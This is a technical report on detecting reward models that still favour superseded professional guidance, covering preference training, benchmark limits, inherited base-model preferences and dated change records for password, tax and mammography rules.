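# Detecting Outdated Reward Models After Professional Guidelines Change

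## What a reward model is, and when it is out of date

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer to a prompt. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants, use these scores to train a model or to choose among its answers. They need a reward model because no program can check the answers to most of the questions people ask, and human graders cannot read everything that a training run produces. The reward model's scores reflect what the graders thought was right when they did the grading. When a medical society, a tax authority or a standards body later replaces a rule, the reward model may still rank an answer that follows the old rule above one that follows the new rule.

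### Training on comparisons

The classic design is the scalar reward model, which outputs a single number for each answer. Its training data are comparisons: an annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, though an automatic check or another language model sometimes makes the choice. Developers typically take an existing language model, add a small output layer that yields a number, and adjust the weights until the chosen answers tend to score above the rejected ones. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

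P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a patient asks at what age to start a screening test. Answer A gives 50 and scores 2.1, and answer B gives 45 and scores 0.9. The difference is 1.2, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.77 that an annotator prefers A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.26 and the scores change little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.46 and the update pushes the scores towards the opposite order.

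Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 102.1 and 100.9 would give the same 0.77. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that this training objective constrains the scores relative to each other but not their absolute level. A single score of 2.1 therefore doesn't show which rule a reward model favours, and a tester has to compare two answers to the same prompt.

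The formula also doesn't record why the annotator preferred A. Correctness, tone and length are all combined into one number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a scalar reward model that scored answers to "What is the capital of Italy?". The bare answer "Rome" received the highest score, and opening with the harmless words "It is" lowered the score. An answer based on old guidance could outscore a newer one because of a similarly trivial difference.

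### Judges, rubrics and the use of scores

Many teams prompt a general-purpose language model to grade answers. Under the typical instructions reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025), such an LLM judge compares two assistants' answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignores their order and length, and ends with a verdict for one side or a tie. These criteria don't include whether the advice is still in force. The judge can consider this only under "accuracy", using what it learned in training or what someone has added to the prompt.

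A rubric leaves less to the judge. Experts write a list of weighted criteria, say three points for the right starting age and one for advising the patient to talk to a doctor, and the grader awards points line by line. If the starting age changes, an editor can correct that line. A scalar reward model has no line to edit, so its developers would need new comparisons and further training. Liu and colleagues report that judges that write a critique before scoring often do better than scalar models on reasoning tasks, but usually take longer.

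Scores from any of these graders go to three main uses, and an outdated score does different damage in each.

- In reinforcement learning, the policy model (the one that writes the answers) produces candidates, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A preference for the old rule can in this way pass into the policy model's weights.
- In best-of-N sampling, the policy model writes several answers and the system shows the one with the highest score. The size of the gap is irrelevant here: a lead of 0.01 is enough to put the old answer on the screen, even when the policy model had also written the new one.
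- In data filtering, developers keep high-scoring answers for later training and discard the rest. Correct new answers may then never reach the training set.

### Adding the date

Suppose the medical society lowers the starting age from 50 to 45 on 1 March 2026. The answer "50" should score higher before the change and "45" after it. A scalar reward model computes its scores only from the text of the prompt and answer. If the prompt contains no date, that text is the same in February and April, so the model gives "50" a score of 2.1 and "45" a score of 0.9 in both months. No fixed pair of scores could be correct in both.

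Staleness here means a reward model's tendency to score superseded guidance above the guidance in force. Superseded guidance was once valid, but a later decision has replaced or withdrawn it for the case and date in question. The date matters because a lawyer who asks what a doctor should have advised in 2025 needs the answer "50", and a reward model that always scored the newest rule higher would prefer the wrong answer. The correct ordering depends on the prompt, the two answers and the date together. *Engram Injection* (2026), which concerns the memory of language models rather than reward models, states the same requirement for a changed fact. The model should give the old value the higher probability before the update and the new value the higher probability afterwards.

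An early formal treatment for preference training came from Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. They gave the reward a third argument, time, and wrote the Bradley-Terry formula as

P(a preferred to a′ | x, t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t))

Non-Stationary DPO extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. It targets the reward function at the current time, T, and multiplies the loss for a comparison from time t by γ^(T−t−1), with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a value used in several experiments, a comparison from fifty time steps back counts about 8% as much as the most recent one.

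Son and colleagues tested this on drift they created themselves. In one data set, they labelled the earlier comparisons with one reward model and the later ones with another. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, methods that ignored time fell behind by as much as 20%, because they mostly learned the old ordering. In a second data set, the labels shifted gradually from American survey opinion to that of another country, and adding the time step to the prompt did not meaningfully help ordinary DPO. This is weak evidence that a date in the prompt may not solve the problem, since a bare step number is a much weaker cue than a calendar date attached to a known rule.

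For professional guidance, the notation seems more useful than the remedy of discounting comparisons by age. Discounting gives less weight to every old comparison, even though much of a field's older guidance may still be in force. A regulator can also replace a rule a week after annotators applied it, so even a recent comparison can be out of date. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes retraining, the usual alternative, as costly and slow whenever preferences shift.

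It is easier to tell which professional standard a model should follow than which of a person's changing preferences, the subject of this literature. A replaced tax rule, for example, usually comes with an issuing body and an effective date, which settle most of the question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When shown the same pair again, participants changed their choice around 6–20% of the time. Bradley-Terry models fitted to the least stable participants generally made more errors the further a question was from the training session. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone whether a person had reconsidered or was just tired, so it was unclear which preference a model should follow.

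Nobody appears to have published a test of a trained scalar reward model on successive versions of professional guidance. The closest evidence comes from models that answer questions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models without access to outside sources on statutory amendments passed after their training data ended, and in most cases the models confidently applied the superseded provisions. Reward models could plausibly become outdated in the same way, since developers often build them from the same kind of language model.

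### What staleness is not

A reward model can disagree with experts in four situations that are easy to confuse. The profession may have changed its standard, users may have started asking different things, someone may have altered the model, or the model may have been wrong on the point all along. This report calls a model out of date only in the first situation.

A reward model's accuracy can also decline because the questions change, and this looks much like the decline caused by a replaced rule. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the scalar reward models behind Meta's social chat characters. A model trained on comparisons up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs from its latest batch, but on only 56–58% of pairs from the next three batches, where guessing would give 50%. Nie and colleagues had deliberately kept the annotation guidelines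 consistent, so the conversations and answers had changed while the standard had mostly stayed the same. Their later models support this reading. The one trained on data up to late December scored 74.2% on both the September and December batches, so it had learned the new material without losing the old. If a rule had been replaced, no model could match both the old and new labels on identical undated prompts, because the labels would contradict each other.

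Changing the grader can change its verdicts even when the questions and standards stay the same. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used LLM judges as the reward for teaching small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One judge returned a probability that an answer was correct, and the answer earned the reward if that probability was above a threshold the researchers chose. With the default threshold, the trained Llama model almost never refused to name capitals of former states that it had known before training. With a threshold strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers, it refused to name 98% of them. The judge's weights were the same in both runs. A new prompt, a revised rubric or an unannounced update by the judge's provider may have similar effects.

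The same experiment also shows that a grader can be wrong from the start. At the strict cut, the judges accepted correct answers about former states far less often than correct answers about present-day ones, although facts such as the capital of the Roman Empire had not changed in the meantime. In a legal example, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a language model graded written judgments for a Polish qualifying exam, and its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. Some errors of this kind have little to do with the subject. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines rewordings that keep the meaning of a text but reverse which answer scores higher. A reward model that marks down "45" because that answer is wordier would do so even if the medical society had never revised its guideline, and new comparisons about screening ages might not fix the error.

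### Why a good benchmark score does not rule it out

The standard way to check a reward model is to run it on a fixed set of prompts with answers already labelled right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most domains, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones. No domain tests whether an answer was valid on a given date.

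Even if some of the 475 factuality prompts touch on a rule that has since changed, failing them would barely affect the total score. If there were ten such prompts, with up-to-date labels, a reward model that failed them all would lose about 2 points on factuality and, because the overall score averages the six domains equally, about a third of a point overall. The best model that Malik and colleagues list scored 84.6 on factuality, so the roughly 15% it missed could easily include errors of this kind. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) makes a related complaint that fixed test sets typically give no information on separate dimensions of preference.

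The labels may also be out of date. For factuality, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each answer independently and kept the label only where both agreed, with spot checks by hand. If both models had learned the same old rule, they would agree on it. A label fixed in 2025 also can't reflect a rule issued in 2026. On an affected item, the benchmark would then mark an outdated reward model as right and an updated one as wrong.

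Benchmark scores do not reliably predict how well a reward model works in use. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their successor to it match results in use much better, particularly for best-of-N sampling, but warn that the highest-scoring reward model can still be a poor choice for training a policy model of a different lineage. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlation between two existing benchmarks of personal preference and best-of-N results was only 0.09.

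A narrow fault can matter much more than its share of an average suggests. Yue and Vance trained a Llama model on 750 questions, including twelve about former capitals that it could already answer. In a copy of one judge's verdicts, at a moderate cut, they changed only the verdicts on those twelve. On questions outside the training set, the trained model refused 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when the grader had accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when the grader had rejected them all. Its overall rate of "I don't know" stayed between 6% and 8%. Whether twelve outdated verdicts on a clinical or tax question would spread in the same way is untested.

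## How superseded guidance gets into a reward model

Old guidance can reach a reward model's weights in two ways. Annotators may have chosen the better answer while the old rule was in force, so that training taught the model to repeat their choice. Or the language model on which developers built the reward model may have absorbed the old rule from its own training text, before anyone compared two answers. (An LLM judge can also pick up an old rule from an outdated rubric or reference answer, with nothing wrong in its weights.)

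### Labels given under the old standard

In the screening example, an annotator who preferred "50" in February 2026 made no mistake. But the comparison stays in the data set, and unless someone stored its date, it looks just like a comparison made in April.

Suppose the training data contain n comparisons that favour the old answer to an undated prompt and m that favour the new one. Write Δ for the reward margin, the score of the new answer minus the score of the old one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the total loss on these comparisons is

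L(Δ) = −m log σ(Δ) − n log(1 − σ(Δ))

The loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = m / (m + n), so Δ = log(m / n), where Δ is the current answer's score minus the outdated answer's, and m and n are the numbers of new and old comparisons. With 90 old comparisons and 10 new ones, this margin is −2.2, so the model scores the outdated answer well above the current one, in agreement with its training data. Another 50 new comparisons would only raise the margin to −0.4. Deleting the 90 old comparisons would work much faster than adding new ones, but a developer can only do that if the data show which ones are old. Real reward models share weights across prompts and rarely reach the exact minimum, so the formula shows which answer the comparisons favor rather than the score to expect.

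New comparisons also have to contain the new rule. Annotators choose between model-written answers, and if neither states the new rule properly, their choice can't teach it to the reward model. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, suggest how common this might be. They gave 14 answering models the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 revised clinical recommendations. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its responses but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. The much smaller Qwen3-4B recognised it in 90.8% and fully incorporated it in 58.5%.

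Qwen3-4B retained plainly outdated content in only 5.9% of responses. More often, it left out a condition, misstated the strength of the recommendation or applied the change to the wrong group of patients. Candidate answers collected soon after a revision could therefore include many that are only partly updated, even when the policy model is given the new text.

A language model used for labelling may accept some outdated answers. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's responses for Zeng and colleagues and judged 52.0% to be fully updated, while GPT-5 judged 57.3% of the same responses to be fully updated. The difference is modest, but GPT-5's leniency would make its labels less reliable at favouring the new rule.

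Public votes are another kind of preference label, and they remain in place after guidance changes. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) compares code from the programming forum Stack Overflow with code written by language models. The representative human answer for storing passwords used a fast, general-purpose hash, which security guidance has warned against for decades. The study attributes that answer's high vote count to its age. The representative model answer used a function designed for passwords, with a separate random salt for each user. A developer who turned such votes into preference labels could train a reward model to prefer the old practice even though its base model had already learned the current one. On some other programming tasks, the models' code was less secure than the human code.

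### What the base model contributes

Scalar reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open-weight reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to these words differed in the same way.

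To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. Runs on a second data set, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, suggested that roughly 100,000 were needed to offset the difference. Even that number did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma.

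These experiments concern values such as "success", which don't become outdated as guidelines do. A preference for a particular starting age for screening might be easier to change, because a few hundred comparisons aimed at one narrow fact could shift it more than general data shifts a broad leaning. But a general data set may contain almost nothing on the rule in question. If only ten of 77,000 comparisons addressed it, they would make up about 0.01% of the data, and the inherited preference could survive because training barely affected it.

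*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) offers evidence on whether base models carry superseded guidance. Its questions come from Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question and are often updated. The full set, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions, and a subset, MedChangeQA, has 512 whose verdict changed between versions of the review. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence that long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help. Eight models had to choose "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" for each question without consulting any sources.

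MedChangeQA is fairly weak evidence that models retain outdated medical conclusions. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32.0% to 40.6% of answers, while random guessing among the three labels would produce about 33%. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, but by less than five points. Llama 3.3 matched the new verdicts better, by 7.4 points. "Not enough information" is also more common among the old verdicts, because the most common change was from that label to a definite verdict. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match 46% of the old verdicts and 31% of the new ones without having retained anything from the reviews.

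Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a test with better controls in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. Each of their 721 questions offers the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible distractors that match neither, and "I don't know". If wrong answers were random, models would choose a distractor twice as often as the superseded option. GPT-5 chose the superseded option in 15.1% of answers and a distractor in 2.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 25.3% and 14.0%. These models' errors therefore disproportionately match the old guideline, even though each question states the year of the guideline it asks about.

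In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 900 questions about everyday security, drawn mainly from published FAQ pages, and had security researchers rate the answers. They then tried Llama 3 and Gemini on 172 questions that GPT-4 had answered imperfectly. All three models still recommended changing passwords regularly and using complicated mixtures of characters, advice that the US standards agency NIST no longer supported. Because Llama and Gemini were tested only on questions that GPT-4 had answered imperfectly, the results can't be used to compare how often each model made this error. The researchers suspected that marketing pages outweighed current research in the training text, but they had no way to check.

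Those models are now several generations old, and the closest newer study doesn't show whether the problem remains. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, tested five models on 270 requests for advice taken from real conversations. GPT 5.5 averaged at least 7 out of 10 on 98% of the prompts, and Llama 4 did so on 47%. Kim and colleagues don't report outdated advice as a separate category. They also left web search on for the commercial models, so a good answer from GPT 5.5 is weak evidence of what its weights contain.

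### When the prompt has no date

A model can contain both the old rule and the new one. If the prompt gives a date, that can determine which rule the model applies. Otherwise, the model applies whichever rule its training made more probable. In the label example, that was the rule supported by more comparisons. In a base model, this probably depends on how often and how recently the training text stated each rule.

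Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied this situation using changes of office holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive. They call it parametric temporal conflict. For a question q and a cue c that supplies a date, a model is in conflict when

P(old | q) > P(new | q), but P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c)

Hossain and colleagues applied this to 8,746 changes and four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the probability each model gave to the two names, first after "Who is the…?" and then after "As of [date], who was…?", rather than letting the models answer freely. To exclude facts that a model had never learned, they kept only cases where the newer name was reasonably probable once the date was given. Between 4.1% and 10.3% of the remaining cases met the definition.

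In these conflict cases, putting "In [date]:" before the question made the newer name more probable than the older one 61–81% of the time. An instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact did so only 15–42% of the time. The first range is somewhat inflated, because the sample included only cases where a similar dated wording had already made the newer name more probable. The gap between the two prompts is more informative, and suggests that telling an LLM judge to "use current guidance" may help much less than telling it the date, although nobody has tried this on a judge with clinical or tax rules.

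However, conflict accounts for only a small part of the outdated answers. Without a date, each model preferred the older name in 53–54% of all 8,746 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 4,700 cases, of which 596 (roughly one in eight) met the definition of conflict. In the rest, even with a date, the newer name was either too improbable or still ranked below the older one. Adding dates to prompts would not help a reward model whose base model never learned the new rule.

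The newer rule may be the better represented one. Vladika and colleagues searched the open training corpus of one model, OLMo 2, for the titles of the reviews behind their questions. Older reviews appeared more often, as one would expect, since people have had longer to cite and copy them. But Guan and colleagues found that models recalled historical guidelines with only 25% to 54% of the accuracy they reached on current ones. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 about the old and new recommendation for each year from 2000 to 2026, it favored the new one in every year on 21.8% of items and the old one in every year on 5.5%. It switched at the right time on only 1.8%. A reward model built on a model like this might often judge current cases correctly but mark down a correct answer about what a doctor should have done in 2015.

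### Stale recall and invention

A wrong answer may also have nothing to do with old guidance. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) distinguish stale recall, where a model gives an answer that was once correct, from confabulation, where it gives an answer that was never correct. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it gave a name that matched no coach on record.

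Both answers read equally well, so Elbadry and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on six instruction-tuned models. The probes distinguished stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing. Other probes, trained to detect whether a fact had changed since the model's training ended, reached 0.83 to 0.95. Standard methods based on the model's uncertainty or the correctness of its answer scored between 0.49 and 0.57. The probes could have succeeded partly by reading the year in the question, so these figures cover only questions about years after training ended. Without that restriction, the scores were about 0.07 higher on average.

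Hossain and colleagues' own probe did much worse, scoring only 0.47 to 0.66 at picking out conflict cases from undated questions. The two results are compatible because the probes were built to detect different things. Elbadry and colleagues tested for facts that changed after training, where the new answer was never in the model's training data. In a conflict case, both answers were in the training data and the model ranks the old one higher. A guideline revised some years before the base model's training ended would more likely be a conflict case, which is harder to detect.

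The distinction matters for a reward model because the remedies differ. If the model scores "50" above "45", the old guideline is a plausible cause. If it also scores "55" above "45", and no society ever recommended 55, new labels on that one revision may not fix the underlying fault.

### From answering models to reward models

All of this evidence on facts and guidance comes from models that answer questions, but there are decent reasons to expect some of it to apply to reward models. A reward model typically starts from the same weights, and Christian and colleagues showed that an ordering in a language model's probabilities can reappear in the scores of reward models built on it. Hossain and colleagues measured such an ordering between two answers they supplied, which is closer to what a reward model does than writing an answer from scratch. If both findings hold for professional rules,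 some reward models will start training with a preference for superseded guidance.

Labelling comparisons under the old rule strengthens the inherited preference, but labels based on the new rule can override it. A reward model only has to recognise the new rule in an answer, which is easier than recalling it, as an answering model must. The answer can even supply a date that the prompt left out, as in "since March 2026, screening starts at 45".

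Other biases could also affect whether a reward model prefers the old guidance or the new. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. An answer that explains a recent change tends to be longer and more hedged than one that states the old rule, so a bias towards length would raise its score and a bias towards confident wording would lower it.

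A limited search in October 2026 found no direct test of a trained scalar reward model on old and new versions of professional guidance. Such a test would not be hard to run, because Christian and colleagues have released their code and the checkpoints from their training runs, including those for Llama- and Gemma-based models trained on the same comparisons. A researcher could use the early and late checkpoints to score pairs of old and new recommendations. If a preference for the old rule was strong early on and then faded, that would suggest it came from the base model. If the preference grew during training in both families, it would more likely have come from the labels.

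## Recording what changed, for whom and from what date

A change record is a dated entry for one rule that lists which sentence changed, who changed it and which cases the change covers. Evaluators need this information before they can score pairs of old and new recommendations. Mistakes in the record carry over into every test item built from it. If the date is six months too early, for example, a reward model that correctly scores the old rule higher for cases in those months will look outdated.

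### The fields of a record

A workable record has the following fields:

- The old and new wording, copied exactly from the two documents, with any conditions and exceptions.
- The issuing body, and the jurisdiction in which its guidance counts.
- The population: the patients, taxpayers or computer systems that the rule covers, and those it leaves out.
- The publication date, which is the first day on which a reader could have known the new rule.
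- The date of effect, from which the new rule governs cases. This can fall before or after publication.
- Any transition period, during which the old rule still holds for some people.
- The type of change, such as a new dose, a wider population or stronger wording.
- The source of each version, with the section number, a saved copy and the name of whoever checked the wording.

Publishers sometimes provide some of this information themselves. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2022), a draft security standard, now opens with a notice giving its release date, its withdrawal date and the document that followed it. Such notices are useful because a draft that was never in force can look much like final guidance.

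### Why the newest document may not apply

Which version of a law applies generally depends on when the events happened. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese court that decides a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016. A new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older law may still govern the guarantee. However, newer provisions can apply to earlier events if they fill a gap in the old law or better protect the parties' rights.

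A rule can also be in force without applying to a particular case. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied the legal definition of a small or medium enterprise in South Korea. New revenue ceilings took effect in 2015, but a transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018, even if their revenue exceeded the new ceilings. Bae wrote the law as a computer program and compared its decisions with what listed companies had disclosed in their annual reports. Adding the transitional provision to the program raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

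US income tax has the opposite problem, because the document comes out before the period it governs. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes each year's inflation-adjusted amounts in a Revenue Procedure the autumn before the tax year begins, so in December the newest one covers the following year. A one-year error matters. When Bae applied the previous year's law to made-up tax returns, the tax changed by at least 1% on half of them.

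To find the right version, a tester needs two dates: the date of the events, d, and the date of the question, q. A reasonable default is to choose

the most recently published version v for which published(v) ≤ q and from(v) ≤ d < until(v)

where from(v) and until(v) mark the period that the version governs for the population in question, after any transition. For someone asking what to do today, d and q are the same. They differ when, for example, a taxpayer prepares last year's return. Legislatures and courts can depart from this default, so the record also has to note any exceptions.

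### Three worked records

The table below shows one record each from computer security, tax and medicine. The password entries come from NIST's 2017 guidelines and their revision, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). The tax entries concern the standard deduction, a fixed amount that US taxpayers can subtract from their income. The mammography entries concern recommendations from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel on preventive care.

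| Field | Password expiry | Standard deduction for 2025 | Starting age for mammography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | Services "SHOULD NOT" require periodic changes | $15,000 for a single filer | Every two years from 50 to 74; individual decision from 40 to 49 |
| New rule | Services "SHALL NOT" require periodic changes | $15,750 for a single filer | Every two years from 40 to 74 |
| Issuing body | NIST | IRS (old amount), Congress (new amount) | USPSTF |
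| Jurisdiction | US federal agencies; voluntary for others | US federal income tax | United States; advisory |
| Population | Services that check passwords centrally | Single filers under 65 who are not blind or dependents | Women aged 40 or over at average risk |
| Publication date | 31 July 2025 | 4 July 2025 | 30 April 2024 |
| Date of effect | On publication | Tax years beginning after 31 December 2024 | On publication |
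| Transition period | Possibly one year for existing federal systems | None | None |
| Type of change | Strength | Amount | Population and strength |
| Source | SP 800-63B, section 5.1.1.2; SP 800-63B-4, section 3.1.1.2 | Revenue Procedure 2024-40; Public Law 119-21, section 70102 | USPSTF statements of 2016 and 2024 |
| Wording checked against source | Yes | Not yet | Not yet |

The tax and mammography entries paraphrase widely published figures and have not had the same check as the password entries. They are drafts until someone compares every detail with the statute, the Revenue Procedure and the two USPSTF statements.

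### Password expiry

The rule on periodic password changes went from "should not" to "shall not" in 2025. Temoshok and colleagues use "should not" for something discouraged but not prohibited, and "shall not" for a strict prohibition. An organisation that made its staff change passwords every 90 days was ignoring a recommendation in 2024, but under the revised guidelines it could no longer claim to conform. Both versions require a change when there is evidence that a password has been compromised, so advice never to change a password is wrong under either.

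A tester who relied on NIST's *Change Log* would have missed the change in wording. For the section that contains the rule, the log lists only a longer minimum length for passwords used without a second factor. To find the change in wording, the tester would have to compare the two full texts.

The advice to change passwords regularly is older still and needs a separate record. According to *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024), every version of NIST's guidelines before 2017 recommended regular password expiry, and the 2017 version reversed this. A tester who uses "change your password every 90 days" as the old answer is testing the 2017 change. For the 2025 change, the old answer would be that NIST discourages periodic changes but leaves the decision to the organisation. A reward model could easily have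 learned the 2017 change but not the 2025 one.

The rule covers passwords that a service checks centrally, but not a PIN that only unlocks a device. It binds only federal agencies, though others may adopt it. Canadian government guidance also recommends ending password expiry, but Apthorpe and colleagues note that some industries, such as finance, still mandate expiry. A prompt about a bank's password policy would need a record of the rules for that bank.

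Even the publication date is unclear. The document has an approval date of 30 May 2025 and "July 2025" on its cover. NIST's catalogue entry for Temoshok and colleagues dates the final version 31 July, while a database entry gives 1 August. The catalogue date seems the best choice, because the approval date is probably earlier than the day the public could read the text. A tester can also avoid the problem by not dating any prompt between 30 May and 1 August.

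The transition period for existing systems is less certain. GCN (2018) reported that federal agencies had until the end of June 2018 to bring existing systems into line with the June 2017 revision. This fits a general policy on an archived NIST page from 2008, under which existing systems were expected to comply within a year of publication. In a 2009 copy, the one-year date applies only to new or updated material in revised documents. If the same policy covers the 2025 revision, existing federal systems had until about 31 July 2026. Somebody should confirm this date before it is entered in a record, and until then it is safer to write prompts about new systems.

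### The standard deduction

In October 2024, the IRS set the 2025 standard deduction for a single filer at $15,000. Congress then raised it to $15,750 in a law signed on 4 July 2025. The increase applies to tax years beginning after 31 December 2024, so it took effect about six months before the law was signed.

As a result, the correct answer depends on the date of the question as well as the tax year. In March 2025, "$15,000" was the right answer to a question about 2025, but by August it was wrong. Someone preparing a 2025 return in March 2026 needed $15,750, even though the newest Revenue Procedure gave $16,100, the amount for 2026. The default rule above gives the right amount in all three cases, while taking the newest document gives the wrong amount in the last one.

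A retroactive change also makes it harder to write a date control, a prompt dated before the change for which the old answer is correct. The old answer here, $15,000, is correct only if the question is about tax year 2025 and someone asks it between October 2024 and early July 2025. A question about tax year 2024 wouldn't work because the deduction that year was $14,600, so neither answer in the pair would be right.

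The amounts also depend on the taxpayer. The deduction for married couples filing jointly rose from $30,000 to $31,500, people aged 65 or over can deduct more, and dependents can often deduct less. The prompt has to include enough about the taxpayer to determine which amount applies. A tester could write a separate item for each filing status, but all of them would test the same act of Congress. A reward model that had never learned about the act would probably fail them all, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

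### Mammography, and what to do when authorities disagree

The Task Force's 2016 statement recommended screening mammograms from age 50 to 74 and left the decision before 50 to each woman and her clinician. The 2024 revision lowered the recommended starting age to 40. An old answer that rules out mammograms before 50 would misrepresent the 2016 guidance, and a reward model might mark it down for that reason alone. The patient in the prompt has to be in her forties, since the advice for a woman of 55 stayed the same, and at average risk, since neither statement covers women with, for example, a known high-risk genetic mutation.

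Disagreement among American authorities is a harder problem. The American Cancer Society's 2015 guideline recommends yearly screening from 45, with the option of starting at 40. The American College of Radiology recommends yearly screening from 40. In 2019, the American College of Physicians advised screening every two years from 50 and a discussion with the patient before then, which is close to what the Task Force said in 2016. In mid-2024, a doctor who left the decision to a 42-year-old woman might have been following the Task Force's superseded guidance or another respected body's current guidance.

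A tester can settle this with a simple condition. Let A be the set of authorities that a competent professional could follow in the case described, and V_a the set of answers that authority a accepts on the relevant date. If the prompt names no authority, the old answer o counts as superseded only if

o ∉ V_a for every a in A

and at least one authority in A accepts the new answer. If the prompt does name an authority, A contains only that one. The table applies this to three prompts dated June 2024 about a woman of 42 at average risk.

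| Prompt | "Start now, every two years" | "Decide individually until 50" | How to count the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the USPSTF recommends | In force | Superseded | In the old-answer rate |
| Asks what the American College of Physicians recommends | Not its advice | In force | Separately, with the order reversed |
| Asks when to start and names no authority | Accepted by the USPSTF | Accepted by the American College of Physicians | Separately, as contested |

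Naming the authority in the prompt is the easiest remedy, but most patients don't ask about the Task Force by name, so a test with only such prompts wouldn't reflect ordinary use. It seems worth keeping some contested items and reporting their results separately. These items show which authority a reward model tends to follow, though they can't show that it is outdated. The answers being compared should also recommend the same screening interval where possible. Comparing yearly screening from age 40 with screening every two years from age 50 would mix a disagreement about age with one about frequency.

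The choice of which authorities belong in A can change the result, so specialists should make it before anyone sees the scores. For example, the UK's screening programme, which invites women from about 50, would belong in a record for British patients, but adding it to the American record would make almost every starting age look contested. Each record should also give the date of each authority's position, because any authority may revise its advice.

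Experts can also read the same text in two ways. In the Korean case, it was unclear whether firms covered by the transitional provision got a further three years' grace after March 2018. The two readings gave different results for 189 firm-years, and the companies' disclosures supported Bae's reading in 130 of them. No official interpretation settles the question. The test would have hidden this disagreement if one person had written both the rule and the answer key. For professional guidance, it would help to have two people fill in each record separately and to mark a rule as contested where their readings differ.

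### Types of change

The type of change is worth recording because there is some evidence that it affects how often models still give the old guidance. The evidence comes from 14 answering models that Zeng and colleagues tested on ChronoEvo, the collection of 1,709 revised clinical recommendations. None of these models was acting as a reward model.

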